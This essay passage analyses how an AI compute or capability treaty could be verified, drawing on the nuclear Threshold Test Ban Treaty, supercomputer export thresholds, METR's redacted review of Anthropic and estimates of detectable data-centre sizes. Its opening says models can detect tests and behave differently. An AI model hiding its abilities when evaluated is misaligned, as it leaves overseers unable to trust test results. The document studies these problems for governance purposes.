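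Recent models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a test that finds no dangerous capability is weaker evidence. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because plutonium's mass doesn't change when it is inspected. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews what each of the agency's tools could offer AI inspectors, but capability can't be measured as directly as mass. If a model fails a task in all of 100 independent attempts, an inspector can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%, but only under the test's conditions. With other tools, or after a little more training, the rate might be 50%.

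Scher and Thiergart conclude that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems, because the science of testing is still at a very early stage.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much access an outside evaluator can get today. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

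Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The redactions covered most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The host also influenced what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, although in September it had named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An inspectorate with treaty rights would be in a stronger position because it would not need the host's invitation to return.

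METR's access made a difference. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level its safety policy treats as a warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. There it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two "plausible". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

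After seeing Anthropic's private evidence, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. A similar disagreement between two governments could lead one to accuse the other of cheating.

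METR also had the cooperation of a company in its own country. An American company would have much more reason to withhold the same material from Chinese inspectors. Inspections under a treaty might not need to reveal as much, however. METR had to look at Anthropic's methods because it was studying how fast the company's research was progressing, whereas inspectors can test whether a model helps with biological weapons from its answers alone. But to test whether a model can automate AI research, the ability MIRI worries about, inspectors would probably want much of what Anthropic redacted.

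### Why compute is easier to check

Counting a site's chips gives an upper bound on how much computing was done there, whatever programs the chips ran. If the chips could not have reached the limit in the time they ran, an inspector can rule out a violation at that site without seeing any code or testing a model. A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but whether the model violates a capability ban depends on the most it can do.

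Inspectors can also check a compute count in several independent ways. Scher and Thiergart say states could start physical inspections immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Power use gives a rough check on the developer's records, and a trusted facility can rerun parts of the declared work to see whether they produce the declared results. A developer can fake one of these records, but making them all agree is harder.

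The comparison is less favourable for a large data centre that is allowed to serve customers, because inspectors must establish what its chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult too, since power use alone is unlikely to identify the work reliably and rerunning the work requires a facility that both sides trust. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. The connections could carry enough data for the chips to answer users' questions in text, but too little for many groups to train a large model together efficiently.

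If states built trusted facilities to check compute, they could also run capability tests there. The extra hardware might then cost little, but the inspectors would still have to bring out abilities that the Prover wants to hide.

### Domestic law and treaties

These difficulties favour leaving capability limits to domestic law. A national regulator can demand documents, question employees under oath and punish a company that lies. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper, urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. No international body could subpoena the American government. A regulator can also change a test when it becomes too easy, and a court can decide a borderline case. A country can correct a faulty domestic test without first persuading a rival that the correction isn't a trick.

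The argument for a treaty limit on capability is that compute may be the wrong thing to limit. A state with better methods could stay below the compute ceiling and still build a model that helps make biological weapons, and inspectors would truthfully report that it had complied. Its rivals might then be less watchful than they would be without a treaty. The ceiling would also forbid large models that are harmless. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on either compute or capability could prevent violations indefinitely, since chips and algorithms keep improving. They think countries will eventually need defences against the capabilities themselves.

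The first argument seems stronger for a rule where each state must prove that its rival has complied. But a treaty could also use capability results to decide when to lower the compute ceiling. Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. If a state found that one of its models, trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, could guide novices through making a weapon, it could commit to the weights and demonstrate the ability in a sealed facility. Hidden ability would not invalidate the demonstration, but inspectors would still have to confirm the training compute, because a state that wanted a lower ceiling might understate it.

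A state would have to admit that it had built a dangerous model, and a state that hoped to use such a model against its rival would keep quiet. The treaty could make the admission easier by specifying that a model trained below the compute ceiling is not a violation. Even so, the parties would learn only of dangers that somebody had found and chosen to report, so they could not treat a lack of reports as evidence that the ceiling was low enough.

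## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Rivals have agreed before to a limit that, like a ceiling on AI compute, does not come from a law of nature. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the American president Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in July 1974, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests of more than 150 kilotons, although nothing in the physics of bombs changes at that point. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of exploding TNT. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) puts the limit at about ten times the Hiroshima bomb.

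### How the number was chosen

In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007) cites seven American and 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973. Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the Soviet foreign ministry, explains that by then both sides had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, so they needed far fewer large tests. Both also wanted an agreement that would strengthen détente.

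American officials began without a specific threshold in mind. In *Nuclear Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a memo from the National Security Council staff to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Lodal said the United States would try to base the threshold on what its seismologists could verify and how much testing it wanted to permit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger asked at a meeting on 20 March 1974 what the threshold would be. Brent Scowcroft answered that they hadn't looked at it in enough detail, and Lodal guessed 5 to 50 kilotons but warned that a limit could affect warheads for the new Trident missile.

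A day later, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, advised Kissinger to propose either no number or a very high one, such as a seismic magnitude of 5.75, which they equated with about 140 kilotons in hard rock. They wrote that such a high threshold would be "an international laughing matter" unless the parties firmly committed to lowering it, and that a threshold ban was "essentially a cosmetic agreement".

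The weapons programmes then set a minimum for the threshold. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, Kissinger (1974) told the agencies that it had to be at least 100 kilotons and that they should plan to finish all essential tests above it by January 1976. In *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974), the Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission asked for a threshold of magnitude 5.8, with five larger tests a year for a limited period. The Soviet defence and nuclear ministries also wanted exceptions, which Timerbaev recalls as one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and others at lower yields. The Soviet negotiators saw that these would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and that megaton tests would be hard to defend publicly. The delegations wrote the rest of the treaty in about three weeks and left the threshold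 blank.

Timerbaev heard how the leaders chose the limit ten years later, from Kissinger's former deputy William Hyland. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought this far too high, and he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, settled on 200. Kissinger then decided 200 was still a bit too high, so Nixon proposed 150. Brezhnev left the room with two colleagues, came back and agreed. Gromyko kept insisting on 200 until the Soviet premier told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room and does not vouch for the story. The 600-kiloton figure also fits poorly with the military's written request, unless the five exempted tests were meant to be that large.

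The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit confirms that the Americans proposed a single threshold of 150 kilotons and that Brezhnev, who said he would have preferred a complete ban, accepted it as "a big concession". Nobody in the conversation gave a technical reason for the figure. The Americans wanted to keep testing up to 100 kilotons, and both sides had cause to fear ridicule if the limit was too high. These concerns set a range, and the leaders bargained within it. Brezhnev also suggested setting aside second-rate matters such as "details about water and sand". He was apparently referring to the geological data the Americans had asked for, and geology turned out to be the main problem.

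### From ground motion to kilotons

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had first considered a limit on seismic magnitude, which foreign seismologists can measure directly. But the same magnitude can come from very different bombs. By their figures, a magnitude of 4.5 could mean 5 kilotons in hard rock or 50 in soft rock. A limit in kilotons treats both countries equally, but inspectors then have to work out the yield from the shaking. They use a formula of the form

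m = a + b log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude, which is based on the logarithm of the recorded wave's height, and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant b describes how quickly magnitude rises with yield. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and its value depends on how well the rock carries the waves.

American seismologists fitted the formula to explosions of known yield, mainly in Nevada, where the government had declassified enough yields for an accurate fit (Evernden and Marsh, 1987). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains why the same fit did not apply to the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Nevada is geologically young and active, and the rock deep beneath it is unusually hot and possibly partly molten. This rock absorbs much of the energy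 of P waves, the compression waves that seismologists most often used to estimate yields. The rock under the Soviet site is old and cold and transmits P waves strongly, so the same bomb produced a larger P wave there, and *a* was higher by about 0.3 to 0.4. Using Nevada's value of *a* would overestimate the yields of tests at the Soviet site.

The US government kept its constants for P waves secret, but the Office of Technology Assessment printed a formula for another kind of wave, called Lg, at the Nevada site. It has an extra term that bends the line slightly:

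m = 3.943 + 1.124 log₁₀ Y − 0.0829 (log₁₀ Y)²

For a test at exactly 150 kilotons, this gives

m ≈ 3.943 + 2.446 − 0.393 ≈ 6.00

If the rock at another site raises *a* by 0.1, the same explosion registers 6.10. An analyst who still uses 3.943 will calculate a yield of 204 kilotons and report a breach.

| True value of a, compared with the value the analyst uses | Yield the analyst calculates for a 150-kiloton test |
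|---|---|
| 0.1 lower | 111 kilotons |
| the same | 150 kilotons |
| 0.05 higher | 175 kilotons |
| 0.1 higher | 204 kilotons |
| 0.35 higher | 457 kilotons |

An error of less than 2% in the magnitude becomes an error of 36% in the yield. (Lg waves largely bypass the hot rock, so the last row illustrates the arithmetic of a 0.35 shift and is not what an Lg reading from Kazakhstan would have shown.)

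Random scatter adds to the uncertainty. American officials usually said their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning there was a 95% chance that the true yield was between half and double the estimate. A Defense Department witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading because a 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both do so was about one in 1,600, so a country could not count on hiding repeated violations.

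This reassurance applies only to random errors. An error in *a* shifts every reading in the same direction, and a state that knew its rival was underestimating its tests could exceed the limit repeatedly. The remedy is to calibrate the seismic readings against explosions of known yield at the site. The treaty's original protocol provided for data on two such explosions in each geologically distinct testing area, but only after both countries had ratified. The US Senate withheld its approval, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the United States did not receive the data that might have reduced that doubt. Many experts questioned the data's value anyway, since the protocol gave the Americans no way to check the yields the Soviets declared.

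### The accusations of the 1980s

In 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit while it waited for ratification. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, asserted in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that the Soviets had violated the limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted a "likely violation" of the treaty.

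The charge rested on two arguments. The P waves from several Soviet tests in Kazakhstan were much larger than those from American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest Soviet tests there had become markedly larger about two years after the signing. The first argument depends almost entirely on how much to subtract for the difference in rock. Panels of seismologists had repeatedly advised the government to subtract more, and it had raised the correction several times in a decade, each time lowering the estimated yields of past tests.

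The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues recalculated the yields of the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 with a correction of 0.35, and got 140 to 161 kilotons, averaging just under 150. They chose that correction because it made the P-wave results agree with those from surface waves, which mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada. The choice did not assume that the Soviets had complied with the limit.

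With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 came out above the limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above it. Some readings above the limit are unavoidable, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will register slightly high. Statisticians at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory looked at the whole pattern and concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

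The argument from growing yields was weaker. It assumed that the Soviets had tested right up to the limit in the first two years, so any larger test afterwards had to be a breach. But they may have moved their large tests to Kazakhstan from their other site, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, and yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviets also offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakh site, which would have been a strange offer from a government that had been cheating, because better calibration would also have exposed past breaches.

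That calibration began in August 1988, when Soviet scientists measured an American explosion on site in Nevada. American scientists did the same in Kazakhstan in September. The results confirmed that the rock accounted for a real difference between the sites. The evidence therefore weighs against the charge of systematic cheating, although seismology could not have ruled out individual tests slightly above 150 kilotons.

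### Slight breaches and on-site measurement

The negotiators had expected some accidental breaches. Bomb designers can't predict exactly how powerful a new device will be, so a test planned for 145 kilotons may reach 155. Kissinger's June 1974 instructions already allowed for up to two slight, unintended breaches a year, and the two governments later reached an understanding to that effect, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces. Such breaches would not count as violations, but they would be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations.

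This sensibly excused a state whose bomb turned out stronger than planned, but the dispute arose because the two sides disagreed about yields. There was no provision for a case where one side thought it had tested at 140 kilotons and the other measured 200. "Slight" also had no numerical definition, so a government that distrusted its estimates of Soviet yields could not tell which breaches qualified.

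The Reagan administration wanted to settle the matter with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the bomb's and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. A more powerful explosion crushes it faster. The government put the accuracy at a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 150 kilotons would mean a true yield between about 115 and 195 kilotons. Chemical analysis of the debris is accurate to about 10%, but it could reveal secrets of the bomb's design.

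CORRTEX requires foreigners and their equipment at the test site for every test they measure. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that this was unnecessary in the long run, because seismology could also reach an uncertainty factor of 1.3 once a few CORRTEX measurements had calibrated the Soviet site. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless wrote on-site measurement, seismic monitoring and inspections into a new protocol. They agreed on the text in June 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after the signing, with the limit still at 150 kilotons.

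### How a compute limit differs

The Soviet case is encouraging because the American accusations were that tests had exceeded 150 kilotons and didn't challenge the figure itself. The two governments also extended the limit to peaceful explosions. Brezhnev had wanted to keep peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals, outside the treaty, but as Timerbaev points out, they can't be distinguished from weapon tests. In early 1976 the Soviets accepted the same limit for each individual peaceful explosion (Scowcroft 1976, *PNE Verification Panel Meeting, March 5, 1976*). Drafters of an AI treaty who want to exempt medical or other useful models would have the same difficulty if inspectors could see only the chips.

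The governments could agree on 150 kilotons partly because they gave up little. They had already tested their largest warheads, and they had time for more such tests before the limit took effect at the end of March 1976. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, far below what leading developers already use, would require a much greater sacrifice. The treaty is therefore evidence that rivals can accept an arbitrary limit, but not that they will accept one that requires them to give up a lot.

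The trouble with a has a close parallel in compute. An inspector who estimates a run from chips and hours has to assume a utilisation. If the true figure is 35% and the inspector assumes 50%, a permitted run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP will look like

8 × 10²³ × 50/35 ≈ 1.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and every other run on that cluster will look too large by the same factor. Inspectors could correct this as the seismologists did, by running a job of known size on the cluster and measuring it. It would be wise to do so before the agreement takes effect, since the test ban's parties waited fourteen years and spent several of them arguing about violations.

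In other respects test inspectors had an easier task, because a kiloton was the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. Its military value changed somewhat, since accurate missiles can destroy a target with a smaller warhead, and Lodal told Kissinger that accuracy already mattered more than yield for most new systems. But a 150-kiloton bomb did not become three or ten times as powerful each year, as a training run of fixed size may with better methods.

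A large test is also almost impossible to hide. Seismometers detect it from thousands of kilometres away, and virtually all the experts the Office of Technology Assessment consulted agreed that outsiders could monitor tests above 10 kilotons well, even if the tester tried hard to cheat. The Americans argued about the size of Soviet tests, but they knew the tests had happened. A training run sends out no such signal, so inspectors must find the cluster before they can measure anything.

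A test just above the limit also posed little danger. Designers learned little from a 160-kiloton explosion that they could not learn from a 150-kiloton one, and both countries already had far more powerful warheads, so they could tolerate slight breaches. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise tolerate a run of 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP as long as their ceiling was far below the level at which models become dangerous. If better methods eliminated that margin, a slight breach would no longer be harmless, but a run just below the ceiling would be almost as dangerous.

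## The supercomputer threshold in export controls

American export law contains an earlier rule based on computing power. From 1991 the United States imposed special controls on exports of computers above a certain speed, to keep rivals from using them to design weapons or break codes. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a machine's hardware without running any software. The limit on nuclear tests stayed at 150 kilotons, but the government raised the MTOPS threshold almost a thousandfold in eleven years and struggled to justify the new figures.

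### From 195 to 190,000

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate exports of about ten of the fastest computers, listed by name. New models kept appearing, so in 1988 the US Commerce Department proposed a general definition of a supercomputer. It set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a famous machine of the 1970s. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tell this history in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study that the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned.

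The United States and Japan adopted a threshold of 195 MTOPS in 1991. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, states that the Clinton administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 in 1993, but Japan protested and would accept no more than 1,500. In 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia, India and Pakistan in the third. In the table, the figures before 1996 define a supercomputer, and the later ones are the speeds above which exports to third-tier countries needed a licence.

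| Announced | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian users |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

On average, the threshold doubled about every 13 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for export to a Chinese family.

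### A lower and an upper bound

Goodman's team wanted a method that officials could repeat each year. They began with three premises, all of which must be true for a threshold to make sense: some important military uses need very fast computers, hostile countries have the skill to pursue those uses, and governments can control who gets the computers.

The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that governments can no longer control. To judge whether a machine could be controlled, the researchers considered its size, age and price, how many had been sold, whether independent dealers sold it, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a two-processor machine for $128,000 that could take up to 18 processors. A buyer could add processors without the company's help, so a computer might leave the country below the threshold and later exceed it. The researchers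 assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale. They also looked at what Russia, China and India could build for themselves, since the bound has to be at least that high.

Military uses set the upper bound on the threshold. Engineers usually run a program on the fastest machine they can get, so the researchers looked for the slowest one that would still do the job. They found a group of research and design uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, including the processing of radar images, and another group starting at about 10,000, including military weather forecasting. A threshold above either figure would let rivals get the computers needed for some of those uses.

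| Year | Uncontrollable up to | Next group of military uses starts at | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 4,200–7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 4,800–7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 7,600–10,000 |
| End of the decade | over 16,000 | above both groups | none for these uses |

In 1997 the lower bound would pass 7,000, and no threshold could then protect everything in the first group. By the end of the decade it would pass the start of both groups. No threshold would then be defensible unless the military had found new uses for still faster machines, which Goodman and his colleagues expected it to do.

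The choice within the range depends on what the government values. It could set the threshold near the lower bound to control everything that can be controlled, or near the upper bound to restrict exporters less without giving up much. The researchers found very few uses between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a threshold of 7,000 would reduce security only slightly.

Officials had long justified the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking, but the study found that essentially all the basic work in both fields could already be done on computers that export controls could not effectively restrict. That left only more specialised uses to justify the threshold.

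The numbers were less certain than the table suggests. Goodman and colleagues had about three months, interviewed engineers about only a small fraction of some 700 military uses, and admitted that the engineers' answers about the slowest computer adequate for each use could be subjective. They also acknowledged that exports of a computer might become impossible to control after one year instead of two, and that scientists with poor hardware might have found more efficient methods than American scientists had.

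### What the government did with the study

The administration's 1996 limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia was 7,000 MTOPS. Its limit for military buyers was 2,000, less than half the speed described as uncontrollable in the study. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, says officials could neither explain nor document how they had arrived at 2,000.

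GAO also criticised the study itself. The researchers had offered no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable, saying only that tracking machines becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. They had not estimated what controlling the computers would cost. They also had not assessed what particular countries could do with faster computers, because the government lacked the data. GAO's own survey found that American companies dominated the world market, that their few foreign competitors were also subject to export controls, and that countries such as China could not readily get computers over 2,000 MTOPS from other sources without restrictions.

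The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, because markets had become so global that a computer could be hard to control even if only American companies made it. The Defense Department said the Stanford study had been just one of many sources. GAO had reviewed all four sources that officials named and found that the administration consistently relied on the Stanford study in public.

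Commerce had a point about leakage, since 17 American computers had illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But a few smuggled machines don't show that controls are useless, and GAO was right that nobody had measured the leakage. The lower bound was therefore an informed guess. If the guess was good, the government acted on it too slowly. The study forecast that the 7,000 limit would become obsolete in 1997, but the administration didn't announce an increase until July 1999.

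### The problem of clusters

An exporter can check whether a single computer exceeds a threshold, but a buyer can connect many smaller ones. In 1995 Goodman and his colleagues decided not to base the lower bound on such clusters. The connections between ordinary workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, so clusters worked well only when the machines didn't need to exchange much data.

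Five years later this was harder to defend. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the threshold was 28,000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. A processor's MTOPS rating depended heavily on its clock rate and left out factors such as how quickly it could fetch data from memory. Experts had found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

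By then a 1998 law required the president to send Congress a report justifying each increase. The report had to cover the availability of faster computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. These topics roughly correspond to the evidence needed for the two bounds. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) had updated the Stanford method and identified 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 of them. The administration had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year.

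Commerce and Defense broadly agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying the government was already studying the matter, but gave GAO no documents to show this.

The dispute over the increase to 190,000 MTOPS was sharper. President Bush justified the increase by saying that 32-processor computers of nearly that speed, based on Intel's new Itanium chip, would be widely available in early 2002, and he named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten in the spring and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a machine. The administration had relied on information from the industry, whose request had prompted the change. Defense Department officials told GAO that the level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control, not by military uses. Computers at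 or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the department's own needs.

The State Department accepted several of these criticisms but argued that they did not affect the conclusion. It said countries could connect ordinary computers to do the vast majority of the same work, so fast computing could not be controlled effectively whether or not the ten companies sold the new machine. Commerce pointed out that GAO had called the controls ineffective for this reason in 2000. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to operate, and that a higher threshold would let a rival avoid those problems by buying a finished machine.

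The State Department's argument is better if a threshold is meant to deny a capability altogether, and GAO's is better if it is meant to make the capability slower and more expensive to get. The government had not said clearly which it wanted. Within the Defense Department, the science office considered the controls ineffective and the intelligence agency disagreed. A treaty that bans training above some amount of compute has to deny the capability altogether, because a rival that reaches the same result slowly has still broken it.

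### New metrics

In April 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, as Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. Its unit is the weighted teraflop, and for each processor the formula is

performance = weight × operations per cycle × cycles per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. An ordinary processor that performs four operations per cycle at three billion cycles a second is rated at 0.3 × 4 × (3 × 10⁹), or 0.0036 weighted teraflops. A vector processor with the same raw speed is rated three times as high. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the president told Congress that the new formula would better distinguish special-order machines from ones that anybody could buy.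 The weights therefore reflected a judgement about which machines to control.

Adjusted peak performance counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. That suited scientific simulations, but AI developers mostly use shorter numbers. An Nvidia A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fewer than 20 trillion 64-bit ones, so the formula leaves out most of the performance that makes the chip useful for training.

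American export rules for AI chips now use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its H100 about 15,800. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences to send China chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but slower connections. A year later the department dropped the connection test and added limits based on performance per area of chip. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

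The government required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on stronger chips. Exporters still needed a licence to send them to China, but officials would consider applications case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed. These chips include the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The score at which a licence is required is therefore far from the score below which officials may grant one, and neither marks a point at which a chip becomes dangerous.

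TPP also does not solve the problem of clusters. Seven H20s have slightly more raw processing speed than one H100, though they are less convenient to use together. Like MTOPS, TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computation. A rule on chips can make a large training run slower or more expensive, but it does not limit the run's size.

### The two bounds for a training run

For a treaty that limits training compute, the lower bound would be the largest run that a state could complete without inspectors noticing. It depends on how many chips can escape them. To estimate it, the parties would need records of how many chips manufacturers have made and where they went, tests of how small a hidden facility inspectors can find, and evidence on how well developers can train one model across scattered sites. They would also have to agree on how long a secret run might last. As an illustration,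 100 hidden H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform

100 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The upper bound would be the smallest run that could produce a forbidden ability before the parties next revise the limit. In the earlier example, a dangerous ability appears in tests at 10²⁵ FLOP and the parties revise the limit every two years. The upper bound is then 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency triples each year and 10²³ FLOP if it increases tenfold each year.

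| Hidden H100s | Yearly efficiency gain | Lower bound | Upper bound | Defensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3-fold | 6 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | yes, including 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 3-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | no |
| 50 | 10-fold | 6 × 10²³ | 10²³ | no |

With a tenfold gain, inspectors would have to be able to find groups of about eight chips, which fit in a single server. The same advances that lower the upper bound also make a hidden cluster more useful to a party that cheats, so a treaty could lose its defensible range faster than the supercomputer rule did. But the parties could reduce the lower bound by registering chips and gathering them into monitored sites. American officials had little chance of doing that with computers already on sale around the world.

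The upper bound on an AI compute threshold depends on the danger it is meant to prevent, just as the upper bound on the supercomputer threshold depended on the military use. If a model that helps make biological weapons took only 10²³ FLOP to train, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be too high to prevent that danger but might still prevent superintelligence. The upper bound for superintelligence would remain a guess, since evaluators have no superintelligent model to test.

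### A rule one state can change alone

The American president could raise the supercomputer threshold without asking the countries it was aimed at, and raised it from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS within five months. Even allies had limited influence. The United States later raised the threshold to 190,000 while the level agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, was still 28,000. State Department officials told GAO that raising it alone might make it harder to reach agreement there on other matters. Commerce replied that the United States had formally kept the common level and only allowed exceptions up to 190,000, and that most members wanted to end the controls on computers.

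China had no say in setting the figure but could obstruct its enforcement. In early 2002 American officials still had more than 700 checks to make on computers exported there, and the Chinese government decided when they could visit. The checks had limited value anyway, because an inspector who found a computer in the right building could not easily tell what it was computing.

Under an agreement on AI, China would have to accept both the limit and the inspections, and the same limit would apply to American developers. Each increase in the supercomputer threshold gave exporters more to sell and foreign buyers more to choose from, so neither had much reason to object. A training limit would instead have to fall as methods improved, and each time both governments would have to give up runs that had been legal the day before.

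## How low a compute threshold can go and still be checked

If inspectors can only look for buildings, the smallest data centre they can find determines the lowest training limit they can enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that size in H100-equivalents, meaning hardware with the processing speed of one H100. They concluded that outsiders could find most facilities of at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody was hiding them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. If a state hides its chips, they think nobody can rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

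Scher and colleagues reached a similar view for their draft treaty. They say 100,000 chips would be easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult.

### What gives a data centre away

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre needs a lot of cooling. Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from satellite images, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why the cooling equipment stops being a useful clue at smaller sites:

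| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other buildings with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly very large ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt facility fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

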